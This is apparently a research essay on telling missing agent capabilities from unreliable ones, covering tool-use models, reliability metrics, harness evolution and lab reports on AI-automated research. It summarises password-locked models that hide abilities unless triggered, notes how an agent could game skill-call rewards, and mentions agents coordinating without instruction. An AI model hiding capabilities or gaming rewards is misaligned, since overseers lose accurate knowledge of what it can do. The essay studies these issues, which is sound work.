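Rewarding the agent each time it calls a saved skill would give faster feedback but risk the same problem as rewarding new sub-agents. The agent could earn reward by calling a route finder for a two-step walk, or by saving a trivial function and running it constantly.

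Zhang and colleagues mostly avoid delay by testing each harness revision immediately on a fixed set of questions, which works because the questions are short and repeatable. Even so, training the proposer on sequences of revisions didn't consistently produce better results than training it on single ones. They still rewarded each revision for its immediate effect, so a change that made later improvements possible got no extra credit.

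A long game could allow a similar test. The Gemma experiments already saved the game state after each round, so researchers could play the next stretch several times from the same point, with and without a particular skill. Rewarding the difference in results would favour skills that help and give the agent no bonus for needless calls. But it would multiply the play needed for training, and each stretch would have to be long enough to include a use for the skill.

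## How to tell a missing capability from one used unreliably

An agent that gets little benefit from its tools may be calling them too rarely or calling them badly. Either fault lowers the score, so you can't tell from the score alone whether the agent lacks a capability or uses one unreliably. A simple formula helps to separate the two.

### A simple model of the gain from a tool

The formula gives the change in an agent's chance of success from having a tool:

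gain = q(cg − (1 − c)h)

q is how often the agent calls the tool when the tool is relevant, and c is the share of those calls that are correct. A correct call raises the chance of success by g, and a wrong call lowers it by h.

Suppose an agent completes 40% of its tasks without a tool. It calls the tool on a quarter of relevant occasions (q = 0.25) and gets 80% of the calls right (c = 0.8). A correct call adds 40 percentage points (g = 0.4) and a wrong one costs 10 (h = 0.1). The gain is

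0.25 × (0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.075

so the agent succeeds 47.5% of the time. If it always called the tool, the gain would be 0.30 and it would succeed 70% of the time. Making every call correct without increasing their number would only bring it to 50%.

A second agent calls the tool every time but gets only 35% of the calls right. Its gain is 0.35 × 0.4 − 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.075, so it also succeeds 47.5% of the time. Reminding this agent to use the tool would not help, but learning to make every call correctly would raise its success rate to 80%.

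Calling the tool helps on average only if c is greater than h/(g + h), which is 0.2 in this example. An agent that gets 10% of its calls right would score 5 points lower by always calling the tool than by ignoring it.

The formula assumes that each task offers one relevant occasion, that calls use no resources, and that g and h are the same for every task. It leaves out calls made when the tool is irrelevant. The most doubtful assumption is that the agent would get its extra calls right as often as its current ones, since it may already be calling the tool on the easiest occasions. If it got only half the extra calls right, using the tool whenever it was relevant would bring it to about 59%, not 70%.

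### Calling too rarely and calling badly

A q of about 0.25 is realistic for small models. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 309 desktop tasks, giving both the same text tools as an alternative to clicking on the screen. The version that reasons before acting called a tool on 23.9% of the tasks where one was available and applicable, and having the tools raised its success rate from 30.5% to 34.5%. The version without reasoning called tools less often and sometimes made up tool names, and its success rate fell from 25.4% to 19.5% when it had the tools.

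Fan and colleagues then trained the reasoning model with a small bonus for tool calls that ran without error. The model's rate of tool use on spreadsheet tasks rose from 0.03 to 0.33, but its accuracy on tasks outside the training set didn't improve. The calls ran but didn't do what the task needed. None of the 23 calls to a pattern-based find-and-replace tool or the 16 format conversions had the intended effect. The software reported success even when a search pattern matched nothing.

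The training therefore raised q about tenfold while c stayed at zero for the harder tools. This was a single training run, and only seven of the spreadsheet tasks with tools were outside the training set. Still, adding tool documentation to the prompt also increased calls without improving accuracy.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, found a case where the models' main weakness was deciding whether to call a tool. They had four small open models answer each question ten times without tools, and counted a model as needing a tool for a question if it got any of the ten answers wrong. They then offered a calculator for arithmetic or a search tool for factual questions. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on 526 of the 2,085 arithmetic problems where it needed one, a q of 0.25. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 76%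 of the problems where it needed one, but also on 45% of those it could reliably solve alone.

Cheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from each model's internal activations whether it needed the tool. In most of the bad decisions they traced, the classifier's prediction was right but the model did the opposite. When they used the classifier to force or block tool calls, Qwen3-8B's rate of bad decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions.

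They call this a knowing-doing gap, though "knowing" may be too strong. A long multiplication looks harder than a short sum, so the classifier may have detected the length of the problem rather than the model's judgement of its own ability. That would also explain why the method worked less well on factual questions, whose wording reveals little about their difficulty. The experiment measured decisions to call a tool, not final answers, but it does show that the activations contained information that could have improved those decisions.

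### Tests that change one thing at a time

A log can't show what would have happened if the agent had made the opposite choice. *ToolGate* (2026) makes this point about tool calls, which it considers worth making only if the expected improvement from the information justifies the resources used. To compare the two choices, a researcher has to restart the agent from the same point, change one thing and run each version several times.

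| Test | If the agent does better | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Remind the agent about the tool, or force the call | It could use the tool but called it too rarely | It ignored the reminder, calls the tool badly or gains nothing from it |
| Supply a tool that is known to work | It can use a good tool, and its own were faulty or missing | It calls the tool badly, misuses the result or lacks something else |
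| Let one model write the tools and another use them | The model that was replaced was weak in that role | That role probably wasn't the main problem |
| Change the harness | The old harness discouraged the ability, or the new one does part of the work | The difference between the harnesses probably isn't the cause |
| Repeat the attempt | Some attempts succeed, so the ability is present but unreliable | The failure is systematic, which may or may not mean the ability is missing |
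| Fine-tune on a few examples | The ability was probably already there | It is missing, or the examples didn't bring it out |

Forcing an agent to make the call is more informative than reminding it, because an agent can ignore a reminder or respond to it badly. When Liu and colleagues reminded agents to consider skills first, the agents' opening plans named 39.9% of the relevant skills, compared with 70.6% on the same tasks when skill selection was a separate job. Testing with the reminder alone would have underestimated how many relevant skills the models could recognise.

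A prompt can also move the failure to a later stage. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), asking Llama-3.3-70B to reason before acting cut its accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%. The model said it would call a tool but never wrote a valid call. In the same paper, the models tested overused tools by default, and telling them to make fewer calls also suppressed calls they needed.

A fair test must include tasks on which the tool is useless. If every task required the tool, an agent that always called it would appear to make the right choice every time. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, When2Call, on which models did much better when a question required a tool than when the right choice was not to call one.

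Less detailed reminders sometimes lead to more corrections. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) compared bare reminders with reminders that also suggested how to change course. Agents fixated on one strategy made a substantive correction after 69.8% of the bare reminders and 59.3% of the more detailed ones. Many of these agents could evidently change course without being told how, although a correction doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the task.

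Giving one model tools written by another separates the ability to write tools from the ability to use them, which most experiments measure together. Suppose a weak model solves 20% of tasks with its own tools and 45% with tools from a strong model, while the strong model solves 50% with either set. Then the weak model's main problem is writing tools, and the strong model can manage with poor ones. The supplied tools mustn't contain answers to the test tasks, or the weak model could score well by copying the answers.

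Fixing one fault may change little if the agent has several. The six stages of tool use run from seeing the need for a tool to acting on its result. An agent that gets through each stage 80% of the time completes all six 26% of the time (0.8⁶), and making one stage perfect raises this only to 33%. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) found something similar in banking tasks. Models that started from the same state differed consistently in how they carried out the task, but local repairs had narrow effects that varied from case to case.

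### Hints and training that add the capability

Several of these tests give the agent help, and too much help can supply the ability the researcher is testing for. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary if the test is whether the model can translate French words.

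If an agent stops using its route finder, "you have a script called find_route" is a fair reminder. A hint that also lists the correct coordinates contains part of the solution, and one that lists the moves contains all of it. To check whether a hint reveals too much, evaluators can give it to a model known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the hint probably supplied the ability.

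Fine-tuning raises the same problem because it can teach a model something new. Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether a training method can recover an ability known to be present. They trained a capable model to give good answers only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good answers through further training that never used the password.

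If a method fails to recover the hidden performance of a password-locked model, the method is at fault, because the password still produces the good answers. On tasks that required long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. When the researchers had no good examples and could only mark answers right or wrong, reinforcement learning still often worked. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such poor answers that it rarely produced a correct one to reinforce.

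When a few examples restore a complex skill, the model almost certainly had most of it already. Improvement after a long training run is harder to interpret. The Qwen model that learned from runs corrected by GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, may have gained new abilities as well as new habits. Giving the same training to a model known to lack the ability would also help distinguish the two.

A password is also a much simpler trigger than whatever makes an agent ignore a script it wrote. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that naturally hidden abilities may depend on context in more complicated ways and be harder to bring out. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards, so an ability may still be there even if light fine-tuning fails to bring it out.

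Researchers could train an agent to reuse its saved skills only when it sees a password, then test whether a few examples of good reuse get it to do so without the password. If they did, there would be more reason to trust the same method on an ordinary agent that neglects its skills.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated attempts produce two common measures of success. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p,

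pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries and a 5.8% chance of succeeding all eight times. It will therefore almost always work for someone who can recognise a successful attempt among the eight, but rarely for someone who needs eight correct results in a row.

Researchers usually estimate both pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, and pass@k, the chance that at least one does, from a fixed set of runs. If an agent succeeds in s of n runs, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k of the s successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose k of all n runs. With seven successes in ten runs, the estimated chance that two attempts both succeed is 21/45, or 47%. The estimated chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 3/45, or 93%, because there are three ways to choose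 two of the three failed runs.

In practice, an agent's attempts across a whole benchmark are far from independent, because some tasks are easy for it and others are beyond it. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on each task in OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and every time on about 36%. Its average success rate in a three-run baseline was 57.6%. If every attempt at every task had independently had that chance of success, the agent would have solved practically all the tasks at least once in ten tries, and only 0.4% of them every time.

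The agent therefore solved about 36% of tasks reliably and 42% unreliably, and never solved the other 22%. An average success rate doesn't show this split.

Ten failures in ten attempts don't prove that an agent lacks an ability, because it can make the same avoidable mistake every time. Repeated attempts measure how much the results vary under one set of conditions. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested agents on the same scenarios in English and ten other languages. All of them did worse outside English, and for most, extra attempts didn't recover the loss because they failed the same scenarios every time. But an agent that can do a task in English has much of the ability the task requires, so the language of the prompt was keeping the agents from using it.

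Random token sampling explains only part of the variation. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set three smaller models to always choose the most probable next token. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell from 61.2% to 55.7% when two of the three runs had cosmetic changes to the screen.

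Clearer instructions raised the GPT-5 agent's share from 45.4% to 57.6%, a slightly larger gain than from letting it retry up to five times without an explanation of what had gone wrong. Some of its apparent unreliability therefore came from vague tasks that it interpreted differently each time. However, the researchers used the marking script to write the clearer instructions, so ordinary users might not know what to clarify.

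### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how success declines as tasks get longer. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and fits a curve relating that time to the model's success rate. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the equivalent for 80%.

In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% made the horizon almost 11 times shorter.

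These numbers are imprecise. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the same model's 50% horizon at 320 minutes, and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level that Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain for the strongest models, because it depends on the 50% figure.

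The gap between the two horizons also doesn't directly measure how often a model fails at something it can do. A model with an 80% success rate on 27-minute tasks could be succeeding four times in five on every task, which would make it unreliable. Or it might solve the same 80% of the tasks every time and never solve the rest, in which case it may be missing specific abilities. Telling these cases apart requires measuring pass^k on each task.

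### Reliability over two years of models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each five times on every task. They used GAIA, which requires web research and work with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Their overall reliability score combines how consistent an agent is between runs, how well it copes with rephrased instructions and software faults, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. Over the 24 months, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

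Whether an agent gets consistent results on a task is only part of this score. For a task with success rate p, Rabanser and colleagues calculate it as

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore drops from 1 to 0.

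Consistency may have improved slowly partly because models are starting to solve tasks they couldn't solve before. This would fit the finding that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Neither explanation accounts for the other parts of the score, such as sensitivity to rephrasing, which still differed a lot between models.

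In one study, agents chose similar kinds of actions across runs but in different orders. This could happen if an agent can use a tool but calls it at inconsistent times. However, the study didn't test self-made tools or sub-agents, and it used only one harness for each benchmark. The newest models it covers are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and both now have successors.

### Which earlier cases have a diagnosis

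Few of the cases with self-made tools and sub-agents have been through even two of these tests.

| Case | Evidence | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leaving relevant skills unopened in a long list | The same models found most of them when that was their only job | Present but unreliable |
| Claude Opus 4.7 starting few sub-agents | A short instruction can restore delegation | Mostly a default habit, though its judgement is untested |
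| Gemini saving almost no skills in Hermes | It saved and replayed skills in Continual Harness | It can save skills, but they may not have helped in Hermes |
| MUSE-Autoskill failing 28 tasks | Human-written skills let it solve some of them | Missing knowledge on at least some tasks |
| GPT-5-Nano doing worse when it could make tools | It misunderstood what its tools were for | Probably a missing capability |
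| Flash-Lite doing worse with a richer harness | The same weak model was also the Refiner | Ambiguous |
| Gemini never calling most of its saved Pokémon skills | No count of occasions when they would have helped | Ambiguous |
| Gemini repeating a broken call at the Power Plant | The harness gave no error message | Ambiguous |

The Power Plant case would be easy to test with a saved copy of the game. A researcher could reload it just before the first broken call and have the harness report that the tool had not run. If Gemini then corrected the format, it could already call the tool and had lacked only the feedback. If it kept repeating the request, the researcher could show it a correctly formatted example. A missing capability would become the likely explanation only if that failed too.

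For the unused Pokémon skills, a researcher could force calls at points where they appear relevant and see whether the agent progresses faster.

It is also unclear why Gemini neglected the sub-agents it inherited in Pokémon Red. When Karten and colleagues switched the Refiner off, every sub-agent call in Red went to an inherited one, which suggests that Gemini could use them. But with the Refiner off, it may have had few or no alternatives, so the result doesn't show which it would choose if it had both inherited and new sub-agents.

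GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness than in another, but the harness with the higher score handled much of the memory for it. The higher score therefore doesn't show that Astra can keep good notes and merely failed to do so in the other harness.

### Whether an unreliable capability counts

For someone who runs an agent once and can't check the result, a capability it uses a quarter of the time hardly counts as a capability. The agent in the first example has a 47.5% chance of succeeding for them, and it would be misleading to advertise the 70% it could reach with perfect tool use.

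The distinction still matters to whoever has to improve the agent. Two agents can both score 47.5%, yet one may need only an extra line in its prompt or a harness that makes the tool call automatically, while the other has to learn to call the tool correctly. Someone who treats both as incapable would miss the easier fix for the first.

An unreliable ability can also be useful as it is if the results are easy to check. A programmer with a good set of tests can run eight attempts and keep one that passes. Greenblatt and colleagues were concerned that a developer who measures only a model's ordinary behaviour could badly underestimate the dangerous things someone else might get it to do.

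The objection does limit how loosely we should use the word "can". An agent with a 1% success rate has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts, and one that presses random buttons will eventually find its way out of a small maze. Anyone who claims that an agent can use its own tools should therefore report how much prompting the agent needed, how many attempts it had and who picked out the successful one.

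## What the gap implies for the pace of improvement

If agents neglect tools they could already use well, developers may be able to fix much of the problem within months through better prompts, harnesses or training. If agents fail because small mistakes add up over long runs, or because the underlying model isn't good enough, progress will probably take longer. Researchers have argued for versions of all three explanations, but few have made forecasts based on them.

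### Who expects what

Karten and colleagues come closest to predicting a quick jump, because they blame underuse on a lack of training and expect large gains from training models together with their harnesses. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports a related argument that many people expect METR's time horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because the planning and error-correction skills an AI needs for a task of several weeks should also work on one of several months. Large groups of agents also coordinated without instruction during an evaluation incident in July 2026, according to an investigation METR published in August.

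The case for slow progress is that errors compound over long tasks and agents get little feedback to learn from. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years, which is some evidence for this. *GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents lack feedback because real tasks rarely come with a correct answer. Without an outside grader, an agent that edits its own harness can end up worse than it began. It may fix a recent failure with a rule that breaks tasks it could already do, overwrite an old skill, or fill its prompt with stale and conflicting notes. The paper presents GUARD as a remedy, so it doesn't predict that the problem will last.

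Others expect agents to get better at organising themselves only as fast as models improve in general. Karten and colleagues describe a capability floor below which a richer harness makes a model worse, which fits this view. People who hold this view can still expect a lot from training, since it might help only models above the floor.

### How much depends on catching mistakes

Suppose each step of a task carries a chance ε of a mistake that ruins the result. The agent then completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n, and the longest task it finishes half the time has about

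n ≈ 0.69/ε

steps. With a 1% chance of a ruinous mistake per step, that is 69 steps. To reach 690 steps, the agent has to make a tenth as many mistakes.

An agent that notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes has an effective error rate of ε(1 − r). If it catches 90% of them, the length of task it can complete also rises from 69 steps to about 690, even though it makes mistakes just as often. Catching 95% doubles that length. People who expect a quick jump think models will learn to catch and repair their mistakes in general, while those who expect slow progress doubt that an agent can recognise its mistakes when nothing in its surroundings reveals them.

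The Pokémon race between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro gives the optimists some support, because 3 Pro still made wrong tool calls but usually noticed them. However, 3 Pro was also a stronger model overall, so its better recovery may have come from general improvement. Todd's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show no clear jump either. The model was slightly above METR's trend at 50% success, well within the margin of error, and about on trend at 80%.

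### A harness evolved with Opus and moved to Gemini

Agents would improve faster if each new model could build on the harness that its predecessor had improved. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is possible in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*. One model does the tasks while a second studies its failures and proposes changes to the harness. Each run has ten rounds of five proposed changes. The second model sees results from only half of the tasks, and the other half provide the final score.

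The harnesses were first evolved with Claude Opus 5.5 doing the tasks, then moved to Gemini 3.8 Flash and evolved for another ten rounds. The table shows Gemini's scores out of 100 on the unseen tasks. "Records" are an account of the earlier changes, given to the optimising model.

| Tasks | Unevolved harness | Opus-evolved harness on arrival | Ten more rounds, no records | Ten more rounds, with records | Ten rounds from the unevolved harness |
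|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 16.36 | 13.94 | 18.18 | 21.82 | 19.39 |
| Text classification | 78.32 | 77.72 | 80.20 | 83.80 | 82.72 |
| Office work | 73.89 | 68.41 | 73.42 | 84.75 | 82.98 |
| Engineering design | 39.13 | 34.78 | 42.61 | 50.43 | 40.87 |

When first transferred to Gemini, the Opus-evolved harness scored lower than the unevolved one in all four areas, including office work (68.41 against 73.89). Gemini 3.8 Flash had written all the changes, but in response to Opus's failures, and a fix for one model's habits can make another perform worse.

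The inherited harness scored much higher with the records than without them. Each entry names a recurring problem, the change Gemini made and why Gemini made it. It also lists the tasks Gemini predicted the change would fix, the tasks it did fix, and the model and benchmark involved. After the same number of rounds, the harness reached 84.75 in office work with the records but only 73.42 without them, which is still below the score of the unevolved harness. A list of the problems that left out the attempted fixes and their results brought it to 79.22.

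However, Gemini reached 82.98 when it started again from the unevolved harness. Compared with that fresh start, inheriting the harness and its records raised its score by less than 2 points, while inheriting the harness without the records lowered it by almost 10. The advantage of inheriting both was similar in coding and text classification and much larger in engineering, but engineering had only 23 unseen tasks. Every figure in the table also comes from a single ten-round run, so another run could change the ranking.

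The evidence that records help is stronger in coding, where Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times using only Gemini. Each time, they evolved a harness on a set of command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.1, then continued on a harder set, Terminal-Bench 4, once with the records and once without. The runs with records finished higher in nine of the ten pairs, by an average of 2.36 points (21.70 against 19.33).

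The same ten runs suggest that the harness changes themselves hardly transferred. The evolved harnesses started at an average of 18.36 on the harder set, compared with 18.18 for the unevolved harness. In the one such run with published scores on the older tasks, evolving the harness had raised the score on those tasks by 4 points.

### A gate that the optimiser thought was its own

One coding run shows how an optimising model can lose track of its own work. An agent had to set up a web server that people could reach from outside. It tested the server with the wrong account, declared the task complete and failed. Gemini then added a completion gate to the harness, which stops the task from ending when recent commands have failed or never ran. With the gate, the agent succeeded in all five attempts, up from one in five.

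Gemini then moved to the harder tasks with this gate in place. With the records, it could read why the gate existed, and it kept the gate while adding other checks. Without them, it changed the gate four times, and two of those changes repaired deadlocks that kept the agent from finishing. It also wrongly attributed the inherited gate to its own first round on the new tasks.

This is like an agent losing track of a script it wrote an hour ago, except that the forgotten item here controls every task. A written history can apparently prevent some of this forgetting with little effort, but it didn't make the new changes work. With the history available, Gemini twice made changes to stop agents from settling for a poor but valid solution, and neither change fixed either of its target tasks.

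A harness can also be too specific to one model. In text classification, Yu and colleagues evolved a separate harness with each of Grok 4.20, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then ran every model in every harness. The three harnesses averaged between 66.84 and 72.24 across the models, all below the unevolved harness at 73.28. A harness evolved from all three models' failures averaged 75.24, about the same as when each model used the harness evolved with it. Developers who want improvements to carry over to the next model may therefore do better to test them on several models from the start.

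### Better models or better harnesses

Yu and colleagues also passed a harness and its records through four generations of Gemini, using Terminal-Bench 2.1. For comparison, they started each model from the same unevolved harness.

| Model | Unevolved harness | Evolved from scratch | Evolved with records, inheriting from the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 21.4% | 22.4% (nothing to inherit) |
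| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.2% | 73.3% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.2% | 88.9% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.7% | 95.6% | 94.8% |

Moving from 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash added 52 points with no change to the harness, while ten rounds of harness evolution with 2.5 Flash added less than 5. This strongly suggests that the base model matters most for weak models. Among the strongest models, the effects of model and harness are closer in size. 3.8 Flash with an inherited harness slightly outscored the newer Argon with the plain one.

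Stronger models also seem to benefit more from a better harness. Evolving the harness from scratch removed about 4% of failures for 2.5 Flash, 10% for 3.5 Flash, 13% for 3.8 Flash and 57% for Argon. The Argon figure is based on one run and 45 tasks, so extrapolating from this pattern would be unwise. If the pattern holds, the effects of general capability and self-made improvements multiply, and it makes less sense to ask which drives progress.

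Which model made the changes mattered less. Replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Opus 5.5 as the optimising model raised the final score on unseen tasks by 1.06 points with one starting harness and 0.05 points with the other. Inheriting earlier fixes also stopped helping with Argon, which did slightly better from scratch. Old fixes may be of little use to a model that no longer makes the mistakes they were meant to correct.

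Harness evolution can be fast. A coding round took about four hours, so ten rounds take less than two days. If a new model underuses its tools for reasons that a harness can fix, its developer could find out within a week of finishing the model.

### Growing harnesses that stop helping

The experiments with Opus and Gemini used fixed sets of tasks. In ordinary use, the tasks keep changing, and a harness that grows with them may not keep improving. *Adaptive Auto-Harness* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 through long sequences of prediction markets, security puzzles and forecasting questions while Opus 4.6 revised Sonnet's harness.

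Most of the quick jump in their best-known result seems to come from Sonnet trading on more markets. Without retraining, Sonnet made correct trades on 22.2% of the prediction markets with an unchanged harness and 80.9% with the evolved one. But with the unchanged harness, it traded on only 31.5% of the markets and was right on about 70% of those. If it had kept that accuracy and traded as often as it did with the evolved harness, it would have scored about 69%.

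So roughly 47 of the 59 points could have come from getting Sonnet to trade at all. This is an upper estimate, because Sonnet probably skipped some of the harder markets. An instruction to always trade might have captured much of the gain, but Liu and colleagues didn't test one. Their evolved harness also improved some decisions, since it beat a policy of always following the market's favourite, which scored 72.0%. On the security puzzles, where Sonnet couldn't gain just by taking part, the evolved harness raised Sonnet's success rate from 37.2% to 50.2%.

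The saved instructions grew in all 16 runs, which used different methods of harness evolution, but four runs ended with a lower overall score than unaided Sonnet's. One of those four started almost 20 points ahead of unaided Sonnet on the prediction markets. Over the next stages, its instructions doubled in length, the share of markets it traded on fell from 47.2% to 3.5%, and it finished 20 points behind. The harness had apparently accumulated reasons not to trade. In another run, the agent started 2.5 points behind on the security puzzles and finished 23 ahead, so early results can mislead in either direction.

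Liu and colleagues also froze some harnesses partway through and compared them with ones that Opus kept revising. The frozen ones fell further behind as the new tasks differed more from those they had been built for, so improvements may need constant upkeep to stay useful. The researchers ran each method only once and couldn't rule out that some market answers had leaked into the agents' records.

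Stricter rules for accepting changes can prevent much of the damage. In *Harness Continual Learning*, a small Qwen model worked through six kinds of household task in sequence. Its success rate averaged 47.1% with a fixed harness. When the software accepted any change that helped on the current tasks, the final average was 63.0%, but success on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 10.9% from its best level. When the software also rejected any change that broke a sampled old task, that drop was only 2.6%, and the final average was 61.7%.

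GUARD doesn't need old tasks with known answers. It turns each task into a checklist beforehand, with items such as whether the agent used a valid customer number, and has the model grade its own finished work. It adopts a change only if the newly passed checks outweigh the newly failed ones. This made agents more stable on several benchmarks, but on one of them GUARD stopped accepting changes in the later stages, so it avoided harm there partly by leaving the agent as it was. A lot of slow progress might likewise involve avoiding harm by rejecting changes.

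### What the laboratories report about their own research

AI research is a good test of long, self-directed work, and the companies that do it have logs of how their agents perform. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that rated Claude as the "lead" on 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). According to Anthropic's own post, the figure was under 1% in February, and the company used its own models to make the ratings. None of the work counted as fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026).

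The rise from under 1% to 26% in about six months could reflect a quick jump in ability or a threshold effect. If Claude improves steadily at many similar tasks, they may all cross the line between "assists" and "leads" at about the same time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same month, announced an "automated research intern", which OpenAI defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Irtafax's Ukrainian summary of the report, *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using agents for the equivalent of 3.1 AI workdays per human workday. However, it also reports that on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the successful attempts in the previous six months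 had needed at least one human intervention.

That figure covers only the successes. If agents had succeeded on 60% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. The interventions also fit more than one explanation. Reminding an agent of a script it has already written fixes underuse, while correcting its reasoning may supply an ability it lacks. OpenAI could do a lot to clarify which explanation is right by sorting the interventions by type.

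OpenAI updated its figures in November. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models. The 46% figure isn't comparable with September's, because it covers shorter tasks and counts all attempts instead of only the successful ones. The wide range in success rates suggests that these agents don't yet have a general skill that carries over to every kind of work.

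### What outsiders have been able to check

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. A survey of Anthropic's staff had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR then studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October, and published the results on 5 November. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the main estimate, which is that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. It found that researchers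 used Claude mainly as an assistant, not as a replacement.

This is the most independent figure available, but only the analysis was independent, since Anthropic supplied the data and the benchmark index. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

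In informal polls at Anthropic, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. They may have exaggerated, but even if they didn't, their answers wouldn't contradict METR's estimate, because one person's coding is only part of what it takes to improve a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at the company. If agents sped up 80% of the work tenfold and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only about 3.6 times as fast (1/(0.2 + 0.08)).

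Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

### When improvement would sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether such a speed-up could keep itself going. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find still better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or computing power if

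direct effect + (effect of capability on discovery × effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The direct effect measures how existing algorithms change the rate of new discoveries. It tends to be well below 1 because researchers find the easy ideas first. If it were 0.3, the product in brackets would have to exceed 0.7.

To apply this to real data, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the current figure at about 9% and rising, based on what companies have reported about their engineers. Over ten points, research would become 2.4 times as productive at 9% per point and 4 times as productive at 15%.

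The estimate is independent of the companies but relies on their reports, and Cunningham and colleagues call it rough. In a METR (2026) note, two of them add that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They say the most uncertain part is how capability affects discovery. Unreliable tool use would matter there, because an agent that could design a good experiment but fails to use the test script it wrote adds less to research than its capability suggests.

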